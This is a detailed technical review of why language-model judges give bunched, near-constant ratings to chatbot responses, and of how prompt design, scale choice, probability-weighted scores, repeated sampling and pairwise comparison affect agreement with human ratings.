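Companies train chatbots on human feedback, which tends to reward polite and encouraging replies. A model trained this way might also rate dialogues generously. None of these studies compared the same model before and after such training, so the evidence is indirect.

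The Qwen3 scores and the high averages for rejected responses fit this explanation, but the essay scores do not. Eleven of the 12 judges scored the Brazilian essays lower than people had, by 23 to 189 points. Every judge also scored every set of English essays lower than the trained raters did. In the cases where ChatGPT and people disagreed most in the 2023 competition, ChatGPT always gave the lower score.

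A new version of a model can also score higher or lower than the one before it. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If training makes judges lenient, it does so only for some models and some material.

Researchers can distinguish a lenient judge from one that misses errors by reading its explanations. A lenient judge mentions the flaw but still gives a 5, as some judges did with the inserted errors in Doddapaneni and colleagues' study. With an open model, a researcher could also have the versions from before and after training on human feedback rate the same responses. This would test the role of training directly, although the earlier version may have trouble following the prompt.

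### Favourite numbers

A model writes its score as text, and some numbers are more common than others in its training text. It may therefore write 95 more often than 92, whatever the quality of the response. Stureborg and colleagues compare this with people's preference for round numbers, and point out that school grades rarely fall in the bottom half of a 100-point scale.

Most scores in their histogram are above 70, possibly because the summaries were decent. But quality can't explain the gaps between the peaks, since summaries that deserve a 92 are surely not much rarer than those that deserve a 90 or a 95. Such gaps are the best sign of a bias toward particular numbers.

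A five-point scale has too few numbers for such gaps to show, so the developer can reverse the scale instead, making 1 the best score. If the judge's scores move from 5 to 1, they follow the meaning of the scale, but if they stay at 5, the judge either has a bias toward that number or failed to follow the instructions. GPT-4o's toxicity scores could reflect either a bias toward 5 or a rating of the conversations as harmless, and a reversed scale would help to distinguish the two.

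### Reporting only the likeliest digit

Greedy decoding can give two responses the same score even when the model's probabilities for the possible scores differ between them. If this is why ratings bunch together, those differences in probability should be in line with human ratings.

It can't be the whole explanation for the ties in *Reference-Free Rating*. The judges there ran at a temperature of 0.7, and ties were still common even though random sampling breaks some by chance.

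### A vague definition

If a prompt doesn't specify what should lower a score, the judge may mark down only the most extreme cases. In the role-play study, the judge had to decide whether a response was understandable in the context of the conversation, but the prompt didn't describe a response that fails. In the toxicity study, the prompt labelled all five scores, but the labels give a judge little help in choosing between "not really" toxic and "harmless". The volunteers' poor agreement suggests that they also interpreted the criteria in different ways.

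Scores can still bunch together when the definition is detailed, though. Son and colleagues gave all four judges the same description of each level, and the Qwen3 judges' scores still bunched near 10. In the role-play study, the smaller judges' scores varied even though the definition was vague.

To check for this cause, the developer can give two colleagues the definition and ten responses with minor flaws. If they disagree about what counts as a flaw, the definition is probably at fault. If they agree and mark down responses that the judge gave a 5, she should look for another cause first.

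### Copying an earlier score

When a judge gives several scores in one output, the earlier scores become part of the text it continues, and the most likely next score is often a repeat. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each summary's coherence and then its factual consistency with the article, along with two other qualities. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, while people's scores correlated at only 0.315.

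This kind of copying makes a judge's scores for different qualities of the same response similar, but not its scores for different responses. It can also lower scores. GPT-4 often gave summaries low scores for consistency after giving them low scores for coherence, although people rated most summaries as highly consistent.

A high correlation between qualities can also come from a general impression of the text, which psychologists call the halo effect. Rating each quality in a separate call prevents copying but doesn't remove the general impression. When Sunkavalli rated qualities separately with six of the cheaper judges, the median correlation between qualities, after allowing for the overall quality of the essays, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. So copying, or something else about rating all qualities together, accounted for about half of the correlation. People show the halo effect too, and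 on two sets of English essays no judge showed it more strongly than the more affected of the two human raters.

The prompt asked GPT-4o to rate several conversations in one output, so after giving the first few a 5 for toxicity, it may have repeated the 5 for the rest. Copying between qualities can't explain the toxicity result, because GPT-4o's scores for the other qualities varied. If GPT-4o did repeat the 5, its toxicity scores should vary more when each conversation gets its own call, and a toxic conversation should score lower at the start of a batch than at the end.

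### Default values for unreadable output

A script that enters the same number for every unreadable output can by itself produce a near-constant score. The Charles University team's fallback score of 3 may have had this effect. When this happens, the most common score is the script's default value, and the raw output for those responses contains no usable number. Searching the saved output takes minutes and shows whether this happened.

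Sunkavalli's script could read every output, which rules out this cause for the essay scores. It is also unlikely where scores bunch at the top, since few people would choose the highest score as a default.

### A model too weak for the task

A judge that can't tell good responses from flawed ones may give them all the same score. That probably happened with some of the grammar judgments that Dentella and colleagues collected from older OpenAI models. But weak judges' scores often vary anyway. In the role-play study, the three small models gave varied but uninformative answers about whether a response was understandable, while the strongest model always gave the same answer.

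In *Reference-Free Rating*, the larger of two Llama judges was much better at ranking responses than the smaller one, but no less likely to tie them. On the five-point scale, the models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each tied about 43% of pairs. Among the pairs it did not tie, the smaller model preferred the same response as GPT-4 in 57% and the larger one in 87%. The mathematics study also counts against a simple link between model size and bunching, because the largest of its four judges, Qwen3-235B, bunched its scores the most.

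The best way to find out why a judge's scores bunch together is to run a stronger judge with the same prompt on the same responses, including some with severe errors. If only the stronger judge gives the flawed responses lower scores, the first model was too weak. If neither does, the problem is probably the prompt or the way the script reads the score.

### Causes that add up

Several of these causes can act together, and each may be harmless without the others. Suppose a judge's assessments of a chatbot's responses follow a bell curve with an average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the judge rounds each one to the nearest whole number, with a maximum of 5. Out of 1,000 responses, about 67 get a 4 and the rest get a 5. If leniency also raises each assessment by 0.3 points before rounding, only about one response gets a 4.

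The same leniency has a much smaller effect on more varied material. If the assessments average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the share of 5s rises only from 16% to 24%.

In the first case, the developer might restore some of the spread in scores by making the judge stricter, having it print decimals, or adding worse responses. Even if one of these changes worked, it would not prove that she had found the only cause.

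## Experiments that change the prompt

When a judge's scores bunch together, the prompt is usually the easiest thing to change. A new prompt may increase the spread of the scores, their correlation with human ratings, or both, but only a higher correlation shows that the scores have become more informative. Researchers test whether a part of the prompt matters by changing it and keeping the rest fixed. Many of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, so their results can't be assumed to hold for newer judges unless someone has repeated the experiments on them.

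### Rated examples

After the 2023 competition, Plátek and colleagues tested how much rated examples help. They had ChatGPT and Llama 2 7B, a small open model, rate appropriateness with and without two examples in the prompt. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings for two wordings of the prompt.

| Judge and wording | No examples | Two fixed examples | Two retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
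| ChatGPT, improved wording | 0.4536 | 0.6136 | 0.5962 |
| ChatGPT, earlier wording | – | – | 0.5462 |
| Llama 2, improved wording | 0.3310 | 0.3756 | 0.3683 |
| Llama 2, earlier wording | 0.3914 | 0.3551 | 0.3756 |

Two fixed examples raised ChatGPT's Spearman correlation by 0.16. The examples must have changed the order in which ChatGPT ranked the responses, or separated responses that it had previously tied, because uniformly greater strictness would have left the correlation unchanged. The gain can't be explained by the examples showing ChatGPT what form its answer should take, since fewer than 1% of the outputs were unreadable even without them. Plátek and colleagues give only correlations for these prompts, so the effect on the spread of scores is unknown.

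Retrieving similar examples for each response did slightly worse than using the same two examples every time, and it requires a searchable store of rated conversations. Llama 2 gained about 0.04 from examples with the improved wording but lost 0.02 to 0.04 from them with the earlier wording. Its best result came from the earlier wording with no examples.

Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, compared ways of choosing examples. Their judge, Falcon-7B-Instruct, rated user satisfaction in four sets of task-oriented conversations. They picked examples at random, by shared words (using a search formula called BM25) or by similarity of meaning (using the language model BERT). These are the Spearman correlations, with averages added:

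| Examples in the prompt | CCPE | MWOZ | ReDial | SGD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| One, random | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| One, shared words | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| One, similar meaning | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Four, random | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Four, shared words | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
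| Four, similar meaning | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.02 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that examples chosen by an algorithm work better than examples chosen at random. They base this mainly on how well the judge separated satisfactory from unsatisfactory dialogues, and the rank correlations provide little support for it. Adding one example improved results on average, however it was chosen, but adding four gave worse results than adding none. Jia and colleagues suspect that such a small model handles long prompts poorly. The reported percentages imply that each test set has only 50 to 100 dialogues, so each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2 or more.

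The same experiment shows that spread and correlation can move in opposite directions. Adding one random example to the prompt cut the share of CCPE dialogues that the judge called unsatisfactory from about 34% to 16%, but the correlation rose. On SGD, the share dropped from about 47% to 10%, and the correlation fell too. People had called 62% of the CCPE dialogues and 48% of the SGD dialogues unsatisfactory, so with the example the judge was too lenient on both datasets.

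They also compared models on Amazon dialogues without giving them any examples. Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all had correlations of about zero, and the two smaller ones called every dialogue unsatisfactory. Alpaca-7B, which is Llama-7B trained further to follow instructions, reached 0.47. Falcon-40B-Instruct called almost every dialogue satisfactory but still reached 0.41, compared with −0.02 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model's scores must have varied above the cut-off between the two labels, so reporting only the labels would have made a fairly useful judge look constant.

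All these judges are obsolete. The role-play study found a similar benefit from examples with the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only for some qualities. Gemini's scores for understandability were constant with or without examples.

### Five, ten or a hundred points

Widening the scale is an obvious remedy for ties. Stureborg and colleagues tried several scales with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on news summaries and measured agreement with experts by Kendall's tau:

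| Scale | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | .332 | .362 | .325 | .337 | .339 |
| 1 to 5, with "weak" or "strong" | .361 | .408 | .345 | .363 | .369 |
| 1 to 5, in thirds of a point | .425 | .453 | .380 | .395 | .413 |
| 1 to 10 | .450 | .433 | .366 | .462 | .428 |
| 1 to 100 | .463 | .423 | .308 | .339 | .383 |

The ten-point scale did best on average. The hundred-point scale did worse, and for fluency it was worse than the five-point scale. The number of available scores is not all that matters. A judge that could write "weak 4" and one that could write 3.67 both had 13 options, but their averages were 0.369 and 0.413, respectively.

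A small example shows how extra scores can do harm. Suppose people rank six responses from A (best) to F (worst), and a judge rates them on two scales:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Score from 1 to 100 | 92 | 95 | 90 | 78 | 85 | 80 |

The judge can separate the three better responses from the three worse ones but can't rank the responses within each group. On the five-point scale, it gives the responses in each group the same score, and its Spearman correlation with human ratings is 0.88. On the wider scale, it gives six different scores, but the order within each group is arbitrary, and the correlation drops to 0.77. If it could also rank the responses correctly within each group, the wider scale would raise the correlation to 1.

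Newer studies disagree about which scale is best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, also falls if one group rates more harshly. Agreement between the students' and the models' average ratings was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale.

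The scale that did best for GPT-4 in 2023 did worst here, including on news summaries. But the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their 0-to-5 scale was not coarse, and the human raters changed scales along with the models. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots and the closest of the six benchmarks to dialogue, the ten-point scale did best (0.570, against 0.517 and 0.470). With only 25 items per benchmark, that ranking could easily be due to chance.

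Choi and colleagues changed the scale for rating dialogue responses, using seven judges from 2024 and 2025. The reliability of naturalness ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across judges on a three-point scale and rose to between 0.91 and 0.95 on a five-point scale. Coherence and engagingness ratings also became more reliable, but moving to seven points brought no consistent further gain. Higher reliability doesn't show that a judge's scores agree better with human ratings, so the developer in the earlier example would still have to compare the five-point scores with human ratings.

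*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best score range varied with the judge and the dataset, so developers can't look up the right scale in a paper. Three points are probably too few, though, if the judge can make finer distinctions.

### Changing only the numbers

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the endpoints of the rating scale, keeping the criteria and answers fixed. GPT-5-mini rated 2,284 answers to mathematics, science, programming and general requests on 13 scales, including odd ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. Kim and colleagues converted every score to a 0-to-100 scale and compared it with the same answer's score on the 0-to-5 scale. On average across the other 12 scales, 14.2% of the ratings moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20.

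Ordinary scales changed scores less than odd ones did. Percentages calculated from the study's counts are 9.6% for 0 to 10 and 10.7% for 0 to 100, compared with 24.0% for 0.74 to 1.48. Rounding alone can't explain the changes between 0 to 100 and 0 to 5, because rounding to a whole number on the 0 to 5 scale shifts a score by at most 10 points out of 100. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

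On the 0-to-5 scale, the judge gave 78.9% of the answers a 5. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its scores were more spread out, and the most common, 4.6, went to only 32.9% of the answers. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the wider spread reflects differences in quality. The judge seems to have favored certain familiar numbers and adapted poorly to a maximum of 4.7.

The shift in scores can also leave the ranking of answers unchanged. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge most often gave a 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. If it gave 7.0 to exactly the answers that had previously received a 5, each would drop 20 points, but the order would stay the same. Son and colleagues found roughly this with research-level mathematics. Changing the prompt template shifted the scores that two GPT-OSS judges gave, but the rankings under different templates correlated above 0.9. However, each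 score was an average of 64 ratings, and single ratings would have agreed less well.

Kim and colleagues recommend telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response. For mathematics problems rated on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction cut the share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. The ratings became more stable partly because they became more uniform, with 95.4% now at the maximum. For general requests, the judge gave the maximum 24.2% of the time with this instruction and 3.0% of the time when the prompt only listed the permitted scores. The instruction may therefore be a poor remedy for constant scores, since it makes other scales more like one on which most answers get a 5.

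Stronger judges' ratings mostly changed less when the rating scale changed. When Kim and colleagues compared a 0 to 5 scale with a 0.74 to 1.48 scale on science and mathematics questions, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's ratings moved by more than 10 points, versus 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The study did not use human ratings, so it doesn't show which scale brings a judge's ratings closest to people's.

### Permission to use fractions

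The clearest measurement of added spread comes from ratings of research papers. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), the open model Gemma 3 27B rated 2,780 health and life science articles from one to four stars, based on their titles and abstracts. When limited to whole stars, it gave nearly every article three. The table compares the whole-star prompt with two prompts that allowed fractions. The effective numbers are calculated from the study's score counts for single runs, and the correlations are between one expert's ratings and the average of ten model scores per article.

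| Permitted scores | Different scores used | Effective number | Correlation | Scores that changed on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stars | 3 | 1.1 | 0.348 | 3.1% |
| Half stars | 4 | 2.2 | 0.355 | 9.1% |
| Any value between | 17 | 4.6 | 0.377 | 29.3% |

Letting Gemma use any value quadrupled the effective number of scores but raised the correlation by only 0.03. Much of the new variation was noise, since almost a third of the scores changed when Gemma rated the same article again with the same prompt. Averaging ten scores removes some of that noise, so a single fractional score might not improve the correlation.

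A small change of wording had a larger effect. Gemma's correlation typically fell to about 0.2 when the prompt said, correctly, that the score should be based on the title and abstract. GPT-4.1 mini, by contrast, did best with prompts that mentioned the title and abstract and worse with prompts that allowed fractions. Across the study's 58 prompts, those that worked well for one of these two models tended to work badly for the other (a correlation of −0.68). Developers who switch to a different judge may therefore need to retune their prompts.

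### One quality per call or several

Asking for four scores in one call costs about a quarter as much as asking four times, but in the Charles University tests the scores were also somewhat less accurate. Llama 2's correlation for appropriateness was 0.3914 when it rated only that quality and 0.3710 when it rated all four. ChatGPT's fell from 0.5462 to 0.5334 with a later prompt, and from 0.4880 to 0.3616 with the competition prompt. The ChatGPT comparisons also switched from retrieved to fixed examples, so the number of qualities may not account for the whole difference.

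Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate several qualities in a single output and varied the position of coherence. Its coherence scores had a tau correlation with the experts' ratings of 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. The likely cause is anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls later estimates towards it.

The same anchoring probably explains why GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people's scores. Anchoring can also increase the spread of scores. GPT-4's consistency scores varied more than the experts' did because it carried over its low coherence scores. A developer who looked only at that spread would have thought GPT-4 was the more discerning rater.

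Newer judges may be no worse than people at rating each quality independently. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that they mix qualities together more than human raters do when both score the same sets of essays, though the question remains open. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still uses one call per criterion in its main runs, to keep one rating from influencing another. Separate calls are safer when the individual qualities matter, but one call may be enough for an overall impression.

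### Reasons before or after the score

An explanation can influence the score only if the model writes it before the score. The evidence is mixed on whether this order improves scoring.

In *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (numerous issues). They changed only the order of the two output fields. The table gives the mean scores and standard deviations.

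| Judge | Score first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 4.66 ± 1.15 | 5.78 ± 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 6.76 ± 0.94 | 7.99 ± 0.94 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.26 ± 1.11 | 5.34 ± 1.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 7.69 ± 1.06 | 7.54 ± 0.95 |

Three of the four models gave higher scores after writing their reasons, while the standard deviations hardly changed. Chu and colleagues suggest that writing reasons first may help a model follow the instructions, which told it to score severely, but they had no human ratings of these dialogues to test this. They also ran the comparison on news summaries, where a high score meant good coherence, and GPT-3.5 again gave higher scores with reasons first (3.66 against 3.27 out of 5). The same change therefore made it harsher on dialogues and more lenient on summaries. Perhaps writing reasons first raises the score regardless of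 what a high score means.

Jia and colleagues found a larger benefit. When Falcon-7B-Instruct gave its rating first, it called more than 99% of the dialogues unsatisfactory, and its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.10 with human ratings. When it analysed the dialogue first, its ratings varied more, with about 76% unsatisfactory, and the correlation rose to 0.23. But the analysis prompt also included instructions to consider the user's goal, the user's feedback and the system's responses, so the order may not explain all of the improvement.

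Other results favour asking for a score without reasons. Stureborg and colleagues got better agreement from GPT-3.5 with a single score at temperature 0 than with the average of several reasoned scores at any temperature they tried. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) offers a possible explanation. A model puts nearly all its probability on one score after writing out its reasoning, but spreads it over several scores otherwise. This spread often improves performance, especially if the user averages the scores, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most likely one. However, the spread reflects the model's uncertainty about one response, and the printed scores may still be identical across responses.

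By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that many judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. This suggests that giving reasons helps some judges apply a standard steadily. It doesn't show that they agree more with people, since a judge that always gives the same score is perfectly consistent.

The effect of reasoning before rating can depend on the quality being rated. When Choi and colleagues asked their seven judges to reason before giving yes-or-no ratings of dialogue responses, average reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.59 for understandability but fell from 0.71 to 0.63 for groundedness (whether a response uses the background facts supplied). Many current models reason before they write any visible answer, so the order of the visible fields probably matters less for them than it did for GPT-3.5.

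### Combining the changes

Stureborg and colleagues combined their best settings (a ten-point scale, one quality per call, no reasoning and a temperature of 0) and tested them with GPT-4 Turbo on three other sets of summaries. The combination significantly outperformed a leading earlier prompt on only one set, which came from the same news source as the summaries used to choose the settings. Its gains on the other two sets were not significant.

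## Reading probabilities, samples and comparisons instead of one digit

A developer can also keep the prompt and read the judge's probabilities instead of its printed score. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to the scores 1 to 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Printed score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.0 |

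The judge prints a 5 for both A and B, but it gives B a 40% chance of scoring 3 or lower, and A only a 10% chance. The weighted mean, which is the sum of each score times its probability, reflects this difference. For A, it is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.5.

### G-Eval's weighted scores

*G-EVAL*, the 2023 method of Liu and colleagues, uses this mean as the judge's score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

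Here the sᵢ are the scores the prompt allows, and p(sᵢ) is the model's probability for each. Liu and colleagues noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominates a judge's scores, so the scores vary little and correlate poorly with human ratings. Models also tend to print whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which causes ties. OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so the team estimated them from 20 samples at temperature 1.

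They tested the method on Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue responses with human ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations. UniEval is an earlier evaluator trained to answer questions about a text.

| Method | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.175 | 0.235 | 0.316 | 0.310 | 0.259 |
| UniEval | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.453 | 0.417 |
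| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |

By Pearson's correlation, the lead over UniEval is much smaller (0.575 against 0.552). These results also don't show how much the weighting contributed, because Liu and colleagues compared printed and weighted scores only on news summaries:

| Judge and score | Spearman | Kendall's tau |
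|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, printed | 0.346 | 0.317 |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.401 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4, printed | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| GPT-4, weighted | 0.514 | 0.418 |

The paper's averages for GPT-4 with weighting don't match its own figures for the four qualities. Those figures average 0.523 (Spearman) and 0.423 (tau) in the preprint, and 0.536 and 0.443 in Liu and colleagues' conference version. In both versions, weighting still raises GPT-4's Spearman correlation and lowers its tau.

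### Do ties explain the lower tau?

Liu and colleagues attribute the lower tau to ties. Tau counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant, so they argue that many ties can inflate the tau of printed scores.

Whether this is right depends on the version of tau. For example, a judge might score 100 pairs of summaries where people prefer one summary in every pair. Its printed scores order 45 pairs correctly and 15 wrongly, and tie the other 40. Weighted scores break 24 of those ties correctly and 16 wrongly, which is better than guessing. τ-a, which divides by all pairs, rises from 0.30 to 0.38, but τ-b, which adjusts for ties, falls from 0.39 to 0.38. τ-b would have risen only if the weighted scores had broken at least 25 of the ties correctly.

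So the explanation can hold for τ-b, but a lower τ-b is not just an artefact. It means that the weighted scores ordered the tied pairs much less reliably than the printed scores ordered the rest, or separated summaries that people had rated the same. Removing ties also doesn't always lower tau, since GPT-3.5's tau rose slightly. GPT-4's probabilities most likely added only a little information about these summaries.

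*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tests this more directly because it reports what happens to the tied pairs. The judges used a nine-point scale to rate pairs of chatbot responses from RewardBench, in which one response is known to be better. GPT-4o's printed scores tied 17% of the pairs, and its weighted means picked the better response in 72% of those. Llama 3.1 8B's printed scores tied 35%, and its weighted means were right in 69% of those. Breaking these ties accounts for nearly all of the accuracy gained from weighting, which raised GPT-4o from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama from 72.2% to 79.3%. Across all the judges and settings in the study, the weighted mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

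Widening the scale to 99 points was no substitute. GPT-4o's printed scores still tied 20% of the pairs, and Llama's 24%.

### What the weighted mean keeps

*TrustJudge* proves that the weighted mean can preserve a distinction that the printed score loses. Suppose a judge assigns probability only to the scores 4 and 5, and gives the 4 a probability of 0.1 for one response and 0.4 for another. It prints a 5 both times, but the weighted means are 4.9 and 4.6. The same holds for any two scores and any two different probabilities below one half.

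The proof shows only that such cases exist. It doesn't guarantee that a difference in probability reflects a difference in quality. The mean can also hide a difference in probabilities. If a judge puts all its probability on 4 for one response and splits it evenly between 3 and 5 for another, both means are 4.0.

TrustJudge prompts the model for a score out of 100 and rescales the probabilities of the allowed scores so that they add up to 1. Rescaling matters because a model may put some probability on tokens that are not scores. If "5" has a probability of 0.8 and words such as "The" have the remaining 0.2, the G-Eval formula, which does not rescale, yields 4.0, even though 5 is the only score with any probability.

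The main test counts conflicts between a judge's scores and its choices when it compares two responses directly. For Llama 3.1 70B, 23.3% of pairs conflicted with printed scores, 15.8% with G-Eval's formula and 14.9% with TrustJudge. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the probabilities at all. But the test counts tied scores as a conflict whenever the comparison has a winner. Adding a tiny random number to each printed score would also remove about half of the conflicts caused by ties.

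Accuracy changed less. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference score than the printed score was in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge. In role-play, the category closest to chatbot conversation, three small judges had average conflict rates of 26.5% with printed scores, 20.5% with G-Eval's formula and 23.4% with TrustJudge.

### Ratings from a model's internal signals

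*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares the weighted mean with two other ways of getting a finer score. The first asks the model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "yes". The second uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input just before the model writes its rating. Wang and colleagues trained a similar probe to detect ungrammatical sentences. The probe for rating responses must be trained on pairs of better and worse responses.

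The table gives average accuracy at picking the better response, over ten sets of pairs. A coin toss broke ties between printed scores.

| Judge | Printed score, 1 to 10 | Weighted mean | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
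| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Weighting helped three of the judges but made Qwen3 14B much worse. Weighting failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, because it did not follow the instruction to output only a rating. Before using weighted means, a developer should check how much of the probability falls on the allowed scores.

Weighted means that vary little can still rank responses well if the small differences between them match differences in quality. Llama's and Selene's weighted means varied very little but ordered responses well. The Qwen models' varied more, and Qwen3 14B's were less accurate than every other model's except Prometheus's.

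Most of these pairs are general requests to chatbots, and the evidence from dialogue is less favourable. In the test by Vasselli and colleagues, weighting removed most of the ties between clean and damaged responses but slightly lowered the correlation with human ratings.

### Reasoning before the score

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that the distribution of ratings for a single response narrowed when the model explained its rating before giving it. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.31 points for GPT-4o and from 0.81 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B.

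This happens because the explanation largely determines the score that follows it. Even if the model is equally likely to write a favourable or an unfavourable explanation, once it has written one it will almost certainly give a matching score. The score probabilities after a single explanation therefore no longer reflect the model's original uncertainty. Averaging them over several explanations might recover it, but the study did not try this.

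Leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of Llama's weighted means from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%. The study used one prompt per setting and asked for only a brief explanation, so longer reasoning may have a different effect. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of LLM judges, reports that longer reasoning, with reflection and exploration of alternatives, has made judges significantly more accurate and fairer. In TrustJudge's one test of a reasoning model, however, the model produced conflicts in 58.8% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. The reasoning model's training had focused on mathematics, which may have damaged its ability to judge.

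### Averaging repeated samples

If an interface doesn't return the probabilities, the developer can have the judge rate each response several times at temperature 1 and average the scores. For the two responses at the start of this section, a single sample of each gives the right order 43% of the time, a tie 36% of the time and the wrong order 21% of the time. Averaging ten samples per response gives the right order about 87% of the time, and averaging twenty gives it about 95% of the time.

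Averaging sampled scores works less well when the scores are nearly constant. Suppose a judge gives a 4 with probability 0.01 to a flawless response and 0.05 to a flawed one, and otherwise gives a 5. The exact weighted means are 4.99 and 4.95. With twenty samples per response, there is a 29% chance that both responses get only 5s and tie.

The cost rises with the number of samples. Twenty samples for each of 1,000 responses means 20,000 scores for every quality. Stureborg and colleagues stopped at ten to limit the cost, and their results with GPT-4 on news summaries were mixed (Kendall's tau with experts' ratings):

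| Scale | One score, temperature 0 | Average of ten, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | .339 | .397 |
| 1 to 5, with "weak" or "strong" | .369 | .373 |
| 1 to 5, in thirds of a point | .413 | .392 |
| 1 to 10 | .428 | .389 |
| 1 to 100 | .383 | .379 |

Averaging clearly helped on the plain five-point scale but made results worse on three of the others. A single score on the ten-point scale beat every average. Stureborg and colleagues suspect that the higher temperature hurt the averages, but they changed the temperature and the number of samples together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The loss of ties is unlikely to be the main reason, because averaging helped most on the coarsest scale, where ties should be most common.

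### Asking which response is better

A developer can also show the judge two responses and ask which is better. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that people find it easier to choose between two chatbot dialogues than to give each a number, because they don't have to keep to the same standard throughout.

Something similar seems to hold for language models. *LLM Comparative Assessment* found that medium-sized open models such as FlanT5 and Llama 2 did better when they compared texts than when they printed scores. But weighted means can reverse that advantage. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B reached at most 74.2% accuracy when comparing responses, against 72.2% with printed scores and 79.3% with weighted means. GPT-4o did best when comparing, with 90.5% against 88.0% for weighted means.

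Many judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped, but the result can depend on how the developer combines the two answers. Suppose a judge prefers A with probability 0.9 when A comes first, and prefers B with probability 0.6 when B comes first. Counting only the printed verdicts gives a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives A a score of (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, so A wins. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

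Comparisons can also contradict one another across several responses. In TrustJudge's tests, Llama 3.1 70B's judgments were contradictory for 15.2% of sets of five responses, and combining the probabilities from both orders cut this to 4.4%. Most contradictions involved ties, such as judging A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. This is not necessarily an error, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

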